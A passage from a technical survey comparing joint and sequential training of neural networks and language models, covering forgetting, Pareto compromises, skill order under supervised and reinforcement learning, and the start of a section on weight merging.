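This score is 1.11 for turns of one step, 0.42 for 50 steps and 0.21 for 100. A network that stays at the joint compromise always scores 1. Sequential training therefore does better on this score when turns last at least 11 steps, although its average loss over both tasks is higher than joint training's at every turn length.

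Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, prove a general result of this kind. They compare a joint learner, which trains on all the tasks so far, with a learner that restarts from fresh weights on each task. The joint learner often has a head start. But if it settles at a higher loss on the current task, the fresh learner overtakes it when tasks last longer than

(T_fresh − T_joint) / I.

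Here I is the average difference between the losses at which the two learners settle, and each T is a learner's total extra loss before it settles.

In their experiments, the joint learner did better than the fresh learner on photographs whose ten classes changed gradually over a decade, averaging 68.1% accuracy compared with 46.5%. It did worse on five unrelated classification datasets, where it averaged 43.0% compared with 47.0%, and on ten simulated robot tasks, where its success rate was 27% compared with 51%. Its lead on the photographs shrank from 21.6 points to about 10 when each task lasted four times as long. Even longer tasks would not have put the fresh learner ahead, because the two settled at almost the same accuracy.

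These scores don't show whether the robot tasks have a joint solution. Both learners made the same number of updates, but by the tenth task the joint learner got only a tenth of its data from the current task, so it may have needed more training.

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that joint training is the right aim for this score only if the future resembles the past. When the tasks' optima drift at random, a learner can do better by training on recent tasks only. In their simulation, the best number of recent tasks to train on was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 when each lasted ten steps, and two when each lasted 100.

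### Is joint training an upper bound?

Many researchers treat joint training as an upper bound on what a sequential method can achieve, and *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes it that way. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) gives the usual reason: joint training uses strictly more information. That paper considers only problems that joint training can solve efficiently.

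This reasoning supports a narrower claim than the usual one: for a given network and task weighting, no parameter setting has a lower weighted training loss than the minimum of the joint loss. A joint training run may not reach that minimum, and the minimum does not limit how well a network can do on a particular task, on new examples, or on a metric other than the weighted loss.

Sequential methods sometimes beat joint training. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) proves that, in a constructed case, going through stored examples of earlier tasks in sequence gives less forgetting and a lower error on new data than mixing them in with the new task. *CGL* (2026) studies models that operate apps and websites. With one task order, its sequential method slightly beat joint reinforcement learning, which reached 82.41%, although the paper calls joint training the theoretical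 upper bound. Joint training on worked examples did better than both, at 83.48%.

Some recent papers no longer call joint training an upper bound. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updates driving planners on seven groups of data and describes its joint runs as "neither order-only controls nor upper bounds", because they differed from the sequential runs in training schedule and number of updates as well as data order. Joint training beat sequential training in all four comparisons in the final simulated driving tests. However, no joint run scored higher than the planner it started from, so neither kind of training improved the planner. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) also labels its joint results as references.

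*Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* (2022) most directly challenges the view that joint training is better. It argues that a few harmful tasks can reduce a joint learner's performance, while a sequential learner that preserves what it has already learned can limit the damage.

In its experiments, each task was to learn invariance to one kind of image distortion. The distortions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were cropping, flipping, changing the colours ("jitter"), adding noise and converting to grey. The distortions for MNIST's handwritten digits were cropping, adding noise, rotating and two other geometric changes.

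The network turned two distorted versions of each image into two lists of numbers. Training then minimised

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where C_ij is the correlation, across images, between the i-th number in one list and the j-th number in the other. The first term rewards numbers that stay the same under the distortion, and the second discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

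The sequential learner also kept a frozen copy of the network from before the current task. To preserve information from earlier tasks, an extra term in its loss penalized new outputs from which a small additional network could not predict the old ones. The joint learner had no such term but trained for the same total number of passes over the data.

To score the networks, the researchers froze them and trained a linear classifier on their features to recognise the objects or digits. They tried five task orders for each collection. The table gives accuracy in percent after all five tasks.

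| Images | Joint | Sequential, mean over orders | Sequential, range over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.14 | 99.18 | 99.02–99.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.55 | 56.14 | 52.24–60.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.76 | 29.61 | 26.47–33.77 |

The MNIST difference is negligible, but on CIFAR the sequential learner did better in every order. There is also good evidence that the grey task was harmful. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on cropping alone reached 53.60%, more than the joint network trained on all five tasks. Without grey, joint training reached 59.57%, higher than the sequential learner in both orders that left grey until last (57.83% and 53.32%). Adding grey then lowered the joint learner's score by nine points. But grey was not the only problem, because joint training also did five points worse than sequential training on cropping, flipping and jitter.

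These results do not show that the five tasks lack a joint solution. The accuracies measure how well a classifier can recognise objects, which was not one of the tasks, and the study does not compare the five invariance losses. A network that responds the same way to a colour image and its grey version must ignore colour, even though colour can help identify objects. Solving the grey task well could therefore lower the accuracy. The extra term may also have helped the sequential learner keep useful information that joint training did not encourage the network to keep.

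Even if sequential training did better than joint training, that would not prove that no joint solution exists. Both learners used the same kind of network, so the weights that the sequential learner found were also available to the joint learner. If those weights give lower losses on all five tasks, joint training failed to find them. If they are better only for recognising objects, the joint loss was the wrong one for training a network to recognise objects. Computing the five losses for both networks would distinguish these cases.

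### A sequential learner that reaches the joint compromise

Peng and colleagues' ideal learner, from the previous section, assumes that the tasks share a minimiser. Nair and colleagues drop that assumption in their Pareto-minimal-forgetting learner, PMF-CL. They give each task a weight α_t and look for the setting that minimises the weighted sum of the losses, as joint training would. By default, α_t is the task's share of all the examples so far.

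For quadratic losses, the learner can do this without keeping the old data. A quadratic loss is fully described, apart from a constant, by its minimiser and its curvature. A weighted sum of quadratic losses is also quadratic, so its own minimiser and curvature are all that the learner has to remember about the past. When task k arrives, the new compromise is

w_k = w_{k−1} + α_k A_k⁻¹ H_k (m_k − w_{k−1}),

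where m_k is the new task's minimiser, H_k is its curvature, and A_k is the weighted average curvature of all the tasks so far. (If A_k has no inverse, the learner solves the corresponding system of equations.)

In the one-weight example, the weight is 1 after task A. The two tasks have the same curvature and count equally, so training on task B with the formula moves the weight halfway towards −1, to the joint compromise at 0. If task B's loss were 3(w+1)² instead, the formula would move the weight three quarters of the way, to −0.5, where the sum of the two losses would then be lowest. The order of the tasks does not affect the result.

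With d weights, the curvature is a d-by-d table, so memory grows as d² but not with the number of tasks. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that, with the default weighting, the calculation is the same as recursive least squares, a method from 1950. Their contribution is to interpret it as a way to reach a chosen point on the Pareto front. The summed table no longer separates the old tasks, so giving one of them more weight later requires extra records.

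They first tested the method on ten linear regression tasks whose optimal weights drifted at random. It reached the joint optimum after the last task, while plain sequential training, two replay methods and a method that penalises changes to important weights did not. It also had the lowest error on the current task, which is surprising because training fully on that task should give the lowest possible training loss on it. The other methods may not have finished training.

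The second test used a linear classifier on handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. The classifier's loss is not quadratic, so PMF-CL replaced it with a quadratic upper bound that equals the true loss at the task's minimum.

| Method | Accuracy on all ten digits after five tasks |
|---|---|
| PMF-CL | 85.85% |
| Replay of 500 stored examples | 71.69% |
| Replay of stored examples and outputs | 48.00% |
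| Penalty on changes to important weights | 20.04% |
| Plain sequential training | 19.61% |

The order reverses for the latest task, on which PMF-CL scored 78.52% and the other methods scored between 95% and 97%. PMF-CL also had the advantage of more training time and memory. It trained on each task until the loss stopped falling, while the others made one pass over the data. It used 23.55 MB of memory, compared with about 1.5 MB for the replay methods.

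PMF-CL found the minimum of the summed bowls almost exactly. The true average loss there was 0.661, but the lowest possible for this classifier was 0.268. The difference of 0.393, about three fifths of PMF-CL's loss, was avoidable and arose because the bowls were much steeper than the true losses.

The method has no comparable guarantee for ordinary deep networks, and Nair and colleagues leave that case to future work. A network with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers. They suggest an approximation that keeps one number per weight, but the bound on forgetting then holds only if the approximate bowl still lies above the loss. A bowl steep enough to lie above the loss everywhere may describe it very poorly. If the bowl is equally steep in all directions and for every task, the method just takes a weighted average of the minimisers found for the separate tasks, which in a deep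 network can be much worse than any of them.

### Unavoidable and avoidable forgetting

The split between 0.268 and 0.393 in the digit experiment can be made for any set of tasks, once somebody has decided how much each task matters. Let L_t* be the lowest loss that the network can reach on task t alone, and let the weights α_t add up to 1. The unavoidable part is

D = min_v Σ α_t [L_t(v) − L_t*],

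where v ranges over all settings of the network. It is zero exactly when a joint solution exists, provided the minimum is attained and every α_t is positive. If training ends at w, the avoidable part is

Σ α_t L_t(w) − min_v Σ α_t L_t(v).

The two parts add up to the average loss above the single-task optima. For the final weights, this equals the weighted average forgetting if the network reached each task's optimum when it learned that task.

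To see both parts at once, combine the one-weight example with the network from the first section that missed its joint solution. There are now three weights, u, w and b, and the losses are

L_A = (u−1)² + (w+b−1)² and L_B = (u+1)² + (b−1)².

Training on A and then on B, starting with all weights at zero, ends at u = −1, w = ½, b = 1. The loss on A is 4.25 and the loss on B is 0, for an average of 2.125. The lowest possible average is 1, at u = 0, w = 0, b = 1, so 1.125 of the 2.125 is avoidable.

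The avoidable part of the average loss has two causes. Changing w from ½ to 0 would lower the loss on A by 0.25 without affecting B, so 0.125 of the average loss is needless whatever the priorities. The remaining 1 comes from ending at task B's end of the Pareto front. That is a mistake if both tasks matter equally, but not if the network must perform perfectly on B, in which case a loss of 4 on A is unavoidable.

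A method can therefore eliminate forgetting without improving the overall result. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) trained linear models on two tasks that conflicted on some of their features. Plain sequential training raised the loss on the first task by 13.94. A method that blocked all changes that would harm the first task kept its loss near zero but left a loss of 13.94 on the second. In a further test, the best joint compromise had half the total loss of either approach. The one-weight example has the same ratio, with a total of 2 for joint training and 4 for sequential training. But the ratio is different if B's loss is changed to 3(w+1)². The joint total is then 3, while sequential training leaves 4 or 12, depending on the order.

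Nobody can compute D exactly for a deep network, but a study could bound it. The study would train a separate network of the same design on each task to estimate L_t*, fix the α_t in advance, and search for the lowest weighted loss using any method, including sequential training. If the estimates of L_t* are accurate, the result is an upper bound on D. Any part of a method's loss above that of the best weights found is avoidable, while the remaining loss may or may not be. The study should use training losses and report accuracy on new examples separately, because generalisation is a different question.

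Training longer can remove part of the gap between sequential and joint training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models trained on tasks in sequence had success rates up to about 5% below those of jointly trained models. More training on the weaker tasks closed the gap, so neither a contradiction between the tasks nor a lack of capacity had caused it.

Störk also proposes dividing the loss into an irreducible floor, a part due to limited capacity and a part due to the training method. Enlarging the network can help to separate the first two. The data alone can be enough to measure contradictions between tasks. For cross-entropy loss, Störk shows that the smallest average increase in loss from using one predictor for all tasks equals the information that the task's identity adds about the label once the input is known. For two equally common tasks that always demand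 opposite labels, this is the 0.693 nats calculated earlier.

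## In language models, is it better to train skills together or in sequence?

The answer depends on the training method and the order of the skills. Developers who train language models on example answers usually mix the skills, and a study from August 2026 found that training the skills in sequence did severe damage. With reinforcement learning, training in sequence can match or beat joint training if the order is good, but it can do much worse if the order is bad.

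Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a question with a complete example answer and raises the probability of each token in that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reinforcement learning studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or close variants. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

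The tasks here are domains such as mathematics and code. They seldom contradict each other, because the question usually shows which domain it belongs to. If improving a model in one domain makes it worse in another, the likely causes are therefore limited capacity and the training itself.

### A gap between two training methods

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained LoRA adapters for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained on mathematics, science, code and logic, either mixed together or one after another in that order. The logic questions were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the average relative change from the starting model.

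| Training | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 | – |
| Supervised, joint | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 | +7.4% |
| Supervised, sequential | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 | −23.1% |
| Reinforcement, joint | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 | +12.6% |
| Reinforcement, sequential | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 | +24.9% |

Most of the 23.1% loss comes from logic, where accuracy fell by 71% of its starting value. The other three domains lost about 7% on average. Logic was trained last, so forgetting can't explain its drop. Supervised training on logic alone raised logic accuracy to 35.0%, while training on science alone lowered it to 10.0%. The earlier stages seem to have damaged the model in a way the logic stage did not repair.

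Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six benchmarks, this time training all the weights of the same model and of a version with 7 billion weights. Sequential supervised training again did badly, lowering the average score by 8.3 points in the small model and 11.7 in the large one. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 8.9 and 5.6 points when the training was joint and by 10.2 and 7.5 when it was sequential, so the near-doubling of the gain in the first experiment did not carry over to full training.

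The joint supervised models also show that the collapse was avoidable. They gained 5.2 and 4.7 points, compared with 5.5 and 3.8 for specialists tested on their own domains. A single set of weights can therefore do about as well as the specialists on average, but sequential training did not reach it.

The comparison between supervised and reinforcement learning is less well controlled than the one between joint and sequential training. Supervised and reinforcement learning used different training examples in most domains, and supervised learning used a learning rate about three times as high. All the sequential runs also followed the same order.

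### Why reinforcement learning might interfere less

Zhu and colleagues measured how far training on each domain moved the weights. The average distance was about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised training. Under reinforcement learning, the changes from different domains were almost perpendicular, with cosines around 0.00001. Under supervised training, the cosines had absolute values between 0.1 and 1, and some were negative.

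Part of their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. They cite an earlier theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues for rewards of either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, training converges to the distribution of answers closest to the original among those that always earn the reward.

For example, suppose the model gives answers a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both b and c are correct. The closest distribution that is always correct drops a and keeps the ratio of b to c, giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A supervised example with c as its answer would push the probability of c towards 1. The theorem measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.92 nats for the first change and 2.30 nats for the second if c reaches probability 1.

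The other part of their explanation concerns how GRPO uses rewards. If the model writes G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, answer k gets the advantage

A_k = (r_k − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The advantages in a group add up to zero. Let s_k be the gradient of answer k's log-probability. GRPO's update follows the average of A_k·s_k. Write each s_k as the group's mean gradient s̄ plus a remainder d_k. Then

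(1/G) Σ A_k s_k = (1/G) s̄ Σ A_k + (1/G) Σ A_k d_k = (1/G) Σ A_k d_k.

The mean gradient cancels, and only the differences between the answers remain. Supervised training has no such cancellation.

Suppose the model writes one correct and one wrong answer to a math question, with gradients (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0). For a code question, the corresponding gradients are (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1). Supervised training on the correct answers follows (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are 1 and −1, so GRPO follows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular.

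Zhu and colleagues use this cancellation to derive upper limits on the inner product of two tasks' gradients. The limit for supervised training is the product of the two gradients' typical lengths, while for GRPO it is the product of the typical lengths of the remainders d_k. They measured a gradient length of about 7.1 for supervised training and a remainder length of about 0.01 for GRPO.

The algebra is right, but it does not explain why sequential supervised training collapsed, with training on mathematics lowering accuracy on logic from 31% to 15%. A cosine of 0.96 means that the two tasks' gradients point in nearly the same direction, so a small step on either task should help the other. Zhu and colleagues prove that supervised gradients have a positive cosine when they share a dominant direction. A higher upper limit on the inner product also doesn't show that the inner product is larger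 or that it is negative.

The cancellation may matter less than it seems, too. If the model samples answers from its own distribution, the expected value of s_k is already zero. The probabilities p_k of all possible answers always add up to 1, so

Σ p_k ∇ln p_k = Σ ∇p_k = ∇1 = 0.

This identity holds only roughly in the experiments, because their sampling settings favoured likely answers. It still suggests that the methods differ mainly in where the answers come from, and less in how GRPO centres the rewards.

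Another possible explanation follows from the definition of a joint solution. In a supervised task, the model must reproduce particular texts, while a reinforcement learning task usually rewards any correct answer. In the example with answers a, b and c, every split between b and c earns full reward. More settings of the weights can therefore solve a reinforcement learning task, so the solution sets of several tasks are more likely to overlap, and training on the next task is more likely to stay inside the earlier sets. Nobody has measured how much this contributes.

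Zhu and colleagues found that not all domains combine well under reinforcement learning. When they combined the weight changes from mathematics with those from a set of logic games such as Sudoku, scores fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games, compared with the specialist model for each domain.

### Order matters in reinforcement learning

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested training on three domains in every order. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on 5,000 problems per domain. The table shows percentage accuracy in mathematics, science and logic.

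| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Joint | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
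| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

Joint training had the highest average, about 8 points above the mean of the six sequential orders. The best order was within 2 points of joint training, and the worst was almost 16 points below it. With puzzles in place of logic, joint training averaged 47.7%, and the six orders ranged from 41.4% to 47.0%.

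In both sets of domains, every order with mathematics before science had a higher average than every order with science first. The same was true with only two domains. Mathematics followed by science gave 83.3% and 40.8%, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Both domains scored lower in the reverse order, even mathematics, which was trained last.

The same problem was worse for logic. After training on science and mathematics, the model reached only 63.8% on logic even with a full stage of logic training, compared with 88.1% for the logic specialist. As in Zhu and colleagues' supervised experiment, earlier training had made the last domain harder to learn. Yang and colleagues do not explain why this happens.

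The logic specialist scored 97.7% on the logic test at the end of its training but 88.1% in the final comparison with joint training, so the two evaluations must have differed. It is therefore unclear whether joint training improved on specialised training in logic.

Cai and colleagues also tried sequential training in their reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics and chat, with the same number of updates as joint training. The table compares the average scores from sequential training with the plain-mixing results given earlier.

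| Model | Mathematics, then chat | Chat, then mathematics | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.7 | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 21.5 | 25.9 |

In both models, joint training did better than one sequential order and worse than the other. The better order differed between the models, so a test of one order on one model could have made sequential training look either better or worse than joint training.

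The Qwen experiments showed two kinds of damage from training in sequence, forgetting and rigidity. Forgetting lowered the average chat score from 47.9 after chat training to 41.0 after a further stage on mathematics. Rigidity means that earlier training limits what the model learns later. A model that learned mathematics first reached only 38.3 on chat, even though chat was the domain it had trained on most recently.

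Cai and colleagues explain rigidity by entropy, which measures how varied the model's answers are. Mathematics training tended to reduce entropy and chat training to increase it. A model that starts chat training with less varied answers explores fewer alternatives. GRPO depends on this variety because it learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. They therefore recommend starting with domains that keep the answers varied.

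This fits the Qwen results but not the Llama results, where training on chat and then mathematics gave an average chat score of −0.1. (One chat benchmark allows negative scores.) The entropy measurements are also only correlational. A direct test would be to hold entropy constant during the first stage and check whether the effect of order disappears.

Adding instruction following as a third domain on Qwen made the sequential results worse. Training on chat, then mathematics, then instruction following gave an average score of 40.3, while training on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following gave 20.2. Joint training averaged 44.6. In the worse order, the mathematics score fell from about 60 after mathematics training to 0.9 at the end. This drop may reflect unusable answers more than lost ability. In earlier trials, Cai and colleagues had seen mathematics scores drop sharply during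 chat training, and they prevented this by rewarding only correct answers in a strict format.

### Damage from small changes, and a quick repair

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) found that training caused damage even though the weight changes were small. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The questions covered many academic fields, and another language model judged the writing.

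Training on code raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6, and training on mathematics then raised it to 66.5. Subsequent training on question answering lowered it to 59.9, and training on creative writing lowered it to 57.7. The other skills declined less. However, training the original model on question answering alone raised its mathematics score to 55.3, so question answering was not inherently bad for mathematics.

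In each domain's specialist, between 77% and 89% of the weights moved by less than 0.0000001. During joint training, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero over the whole network, although individual parts showed some conflict and some agreement. Small, sparse changes and nearly perpendicular gradients are therefore not enough to protect earlier skills, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' explanation.

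Ding and colleagues looked for the damage in the network's neurons. For each domain, they listed the 10% of neurons in each layer that training changed most and the 10% that were most active when the model answered questions. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both domains' lists divided by the number on either list. For the most-changed neurons, the overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains. For the most active neurons, it was 0.515 between mathematics and question answering, and below 0.3 between creative writing and any other domain. Training on one domain can thus affect another by changing neurons that the other domain uses, even if training on that other domain barely changed them.

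To test this, they undid some of the changes that question-answering training had made. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that the two domains had pushed in conflicting directions. Undoing 1.3% of the changes recovered 20% of the lost mathematics performance, while undoing a random 1.3% recovered none. Undoing a larger selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and raised the mathematics score from 59.9 to 63.7, while question answering lost only 0.1 points. This is better evidence than the overlaps alone because it comes from changing the network and measuring the effect.

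Their theory separates the damage to mathematics into two terms. If later training moves the weights by δ, the change in the mathematics loss is exactly

g·δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ,

where g is the mathematics gradient before the move and H̄ is a weighted average of the curvature along the straight path. If the model had nearly finished learning mathematics, g is small and the second term can dominate. The damage then depends mainly on curvature, as in the account by Mirzadeh and colleagues, so a small cosine between the tasks' gradients does not rule it out.

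The same theory suggests why a skill might return quickly. In a direction with curvature μ, a gradient step of size α multiplies the distance from the old optimum by 1 − αμ. With α = 0.05, each step halves the distance if μ is 10, but reduces it by only 0.5% if μ is 0.1. Retraining therefore works fastest in the directions where moving away from the optimum damages the skill most. This assumes a fixed, bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, neither of which describes the actual training.

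The measurements only partly support the theory. After mathematics training, the curvature in the direction Ding and colleagues chose to undo was 4.5 to 7.4 times the curvature in comparable random directions. But it was negative at the end of question-answering training. The formula also requires the average curvature along the path, which they did not measure.

The practical result is clearer. They gave the final sequential model a short extra stage of mathematics training and compared it with the alternatives.

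| Model | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, each on its own domain | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |
| Sequential | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.2 |
| Joint | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
| Sequential, then all four domains again | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| Sequential, then mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

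The extra stage recovered almost all the lost performance in mathematics and reduced performance on other skills only slightly. Returning to an earlier task also helped in the linear models. Each result comes from one run, so the 0.8-point lead over joint training may be chance, but the recovery of more than 8 points in mathematics is hard to attribute to chance. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern, with a smaller drop in performance, in a model from the Phi family.

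### When joint supervised training did worse

Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, found that sequential supervised training had an advantage. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 4,243 Reddit posts. The model had to sort each post into one of four categories (anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression or suicide risk), list the emotions in it, and say whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy for the category and sentiment tasks.

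| Training | Category | Emotions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Joint | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Category, emotions, sentiment | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Emotions, category, sentiment | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The second order beat joint training on all three tasks. However, Bhat and colleagues trained the joint model with one prompt that asked for all three answers in a single response, rather than on a mixture of the three tasks in their original form. This changed both the input and the desired output. Before any training, the model scored 0.01 on categories with this prompt, compared with 0.62 when asked about the category alone.

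After joint training, the model recognised 92% of the anxiety posts and none in the other three categories. Always answering "depression" would have scored 0.38, almost twice the model's score. This looks more like failed training than a compromise between tasks. Bhat and colleagues attribute the failure to interference, but a fair test of that explanation would mix examples of the three separate prompts.

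The sequential results also depend on the order of training and are less impressive than they look. No single model had the best score on every task. For sentiment, always answering "negative" would have scored 0.94. In the first order, training on emotions barely changed the emotion score (from 0.466 to 0.470), although the same training gave the original model a score of 0.600. This may be another case of rigidity. But the model trained on categories for up to ten passes over the data and on emotions for at most three, which may also have contributed.

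### Why the studies disagree

The starting model matters, since the effect of order was reversed between Qwen and Llama. A model with little previous training also has to learn general habits, such as reasoning step by step and giving its answer in the expected format. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on any one of four domains, its accuracy in mathematics rose by 18 to 26 points during training. Much of this gain probably came from these general habits, which any domain can teach. Zhu and colleagues used a model that had already learned how to reason by training on a larger model's answers, and reinforcement learning on the other domains changed its mathematics score by less than 2 points. So transfer between domains, and with it the benefit of a good order, can look much larger in a base model.

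The training method matters too, but "supervised" and "reinforcement" are broad categories. Zhu and colleagues trained on long chains of reasoning written by other models, while Bhat and colleagues trained on labels of a few words. Imitating another model's reasoning requires a model to change how it writes much more than learning short labels does, so it is unsurprising that the two studies' sequential results differ.

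Differences in the amount of computation can also change the ranking. On Qwen, Cai and colleagues raised the final chat score from 41.0 to 47.2 by doubling the chat stage that preceded the mathematics stage. When they doubled the mathematics stage too, the score fell to 40.3. Ding and colleagues trained each stage until it stopped improving and chose the best checkpoint for the current domain, which gives training on later domains more opportunity to damage earlier skills than a short, fixed stage would. Their best model also had an extra stage.

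Joint and sequential runs can differ in less visible ways. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. Cai and colleagues reset the reference at the start of each sequential stage but kept the original model as the reference throughout joint training. A sequential run could therefore move further from the original model before the penalty had much effect.

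Order may explain part of the success that Zhu and colleagues had with sequential reinforcement learning. They tried only one order, which put mathematics before science, and Yang and colleagues found that this worked better than the reverse in every comparison. But order can't be the whole explanation, because when Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics, then science, then logic, the result was still 6 points worse than joint training.

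Noise matters mainly for the small differences. Zhu and colleagues report a mathematics score for the starting model of 83.1% in one experiment and 82.0% in another, and they estimate the uncertainty in the logic scores at 2 to 3 points. Joint training and the best available order often differ by about this much. The collapse of sequential supervised training and the 14-point gap between the best and worst orders are much too large to be noise.

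Developers may prefer sequential training for practical reasons even when the scores are similar. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-Cascade models (2025) with reinforcement learning on one domain after another, partly because answers in different domains vary greatly in length and in how long they take to check. When domains are mixed, each batch has to wait for the slowest answers, and one set of training settings has to suit every domain. NVIDIA also reported that later stages rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier ones. Sequential training also lets developers add a domain without repeating all the earlier training.

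Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since three domains have six possible orders and eight have 40,320. In *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum*, Tang, Yuen and colleagues (2026) choose an order for supervised training in advance. They combine the distances between the tasks' gradients with features such as answer length, then look for a sequence that puts harder tasks early and avoids abrupt changes between neighbouring tasks. They also divide eight tasks between two adapters, and report that this works better than one adapter with the same total number of trainable weights. The gradient distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, but the results of Yang and colleagues show that the effects of training differ by direction. Tang and colleagues add separate terms for direction, but they estimate these before training rather than measuring the effect of each order.

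### What falling short of a specialist means

Cai and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained jointly on both skills scored 58.9 in mathematics and 38.0 in chat, while specialists scored 61.3 and 47.9. Their model trained with a longer chat stage followed by mathematics scored 61.6 and 47.2. It had the same architecture as the joint model, so some setting of the weights does both jobs well, and the joint model's shortfall came from its training.

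In the other reinforcement learning studies, too, a single model comes close to the specialists in every domain. The table gives that model's largest shortfall relative to a specialist on any domain or benchmark.

| Study | Single model | Largest shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 1.5 billion weights | Sequential, all weights trained | 0.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Sequential, all weights trained | 2.0 |
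| Yang and colleagues, with logic | Logic, mathematics, science | 1.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, with puzzles | Puzzles, mathematics, science | 1.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | Sequential, then mathematics again | 1.6 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen | Long chat stage, then mathematics | 0.7 |

Measured against specialists, these models are joint solutions at a tolerance of about 2 points. This is good evidence that neither contradictions nor limited capacity caused the larger losses in the same experiments, such as the fall to 56.3% in the worst training order tested by Yang and colleagues. Picking the best model after seeing the scores makes the shortfalls look somewhat smaller than they would be in a new test.

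However, a specialist's score is not necessarily the best a network can reach in that domain. In both of Zhu and colleagues' models, sequential reinforcement learning had a higher average than the specialists, so at least some specialists had room to improve. Cai and colleagues' chat specialist improved from 47.9 to 50.7 with twice as much training, and using that higher score would raise the shortfall in the last row from 0.7 to 3.5 points. With stronger specialists, the same network might no longer count as a joint solution at a tolerance of 2 points.

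The scores also measure performance on new questions, not reward on the training questions. A joint model can earn less reward than a specialist on the specialist's training questions and still match it on a benchmark, because practice in other domains helps the joint model generalise.

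## Can separately trained specialists be combined into one network?

Specialists often combine well, and a successful combination is direct evidence that a joint solution exists. The combined network is a single setting of the weights, so if it scores within 2 points of each specialist on that specialist's task, it is a joint solution at a tolerance of 2 points. A failed combination does not rule out a joint solution, because another setting of the weights might still work.

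Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region*, averaged the weights of eight copies of an image model, each trained on a different task, such as recognising traffic signs or classifying satellite photographs. The specialists had a mean accuracy of 90.5%, but the combined network reached only 65.8%. Training the same model on all eight tasks jointly gave 88.9%, and on every task it came within 3.3 points of the specialist. The tasks were therefore compatible, but averaging did not find weights that solve them all.

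### Combining the weights directly

Merging methods start from specialists that all began as copies of one base model. If w₀ stands for the base model's weights and w_k for those of specialist k, the difference Δ_k = w_k − w₀ is called a task vector. Averaging K specialists gives

w₀ + (1/K) Σ Δ_k,

while task arithmetic adds the task vectors with a multiplier λ that somebody has to choose:

w₀ + λ Σ Δ_k.

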